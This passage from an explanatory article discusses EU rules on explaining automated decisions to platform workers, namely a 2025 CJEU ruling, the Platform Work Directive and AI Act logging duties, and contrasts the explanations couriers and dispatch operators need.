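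A 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may help to fill that gap. The case concerned an automated credit check that led to someone being refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that a mathematical formula was not a sufficient explanation, but that telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. In *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), Covington expects courts to take the ruling into account when they interpret Article 86.

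The Platform Work Directive goes further than the Amsterdam court did, because it also covers decisions that software only supports, and it explicitly includes access to work assignments. Companies must tell workers the main factors their systems use and how important each one is. Workers can ask for an explanation of an individual decision, and the company must provide a contact person who has the training and authority to give it. If a worker asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply. For serious decisions, such as closing an account, the company must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

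These duties could take a lot of skilled labour. If one in a hundred of 35,000 couriers asked for an explanation each month, writing all 350 would take about 18 hours at the J.P. Morgan managers' rate of 19 an hour. At half an hour each, they would take 175 hours, slightly more than one full-time job.

### An answer for a worker and an answer for an operator

A courier who asks why somebody else got Tuesday's orders can use a page-long explanation even if it arrives a week later, and may need it as evidence for a complaint. An operator deciding whether to step in may have time to read only a few words, but needs information about the rest of the fleet, which the courier often has no right to see.

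A company could therefore meet all its duties to workers and still give its operators no explanation they can use during a shift. Conversely, "Vehicle 2 can't reach job B in time" may be all the explanation an operator needs, but a driver couldn't learn from it whether a low rating had influenced the assignment.

Both kinds of answer depend on saved records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which must generally be stored for at least six months. A useful dispatch log would include the time of each vehicle's last position and status message, because a position that is ten minutes out of date can look normal in a list. It would also include any warnings on the operator's screen and any changes the operator made. Without these, an investigator could rerun the software and get the same assignment, but could not tell whether the operator could have noticed that it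 was wrong.
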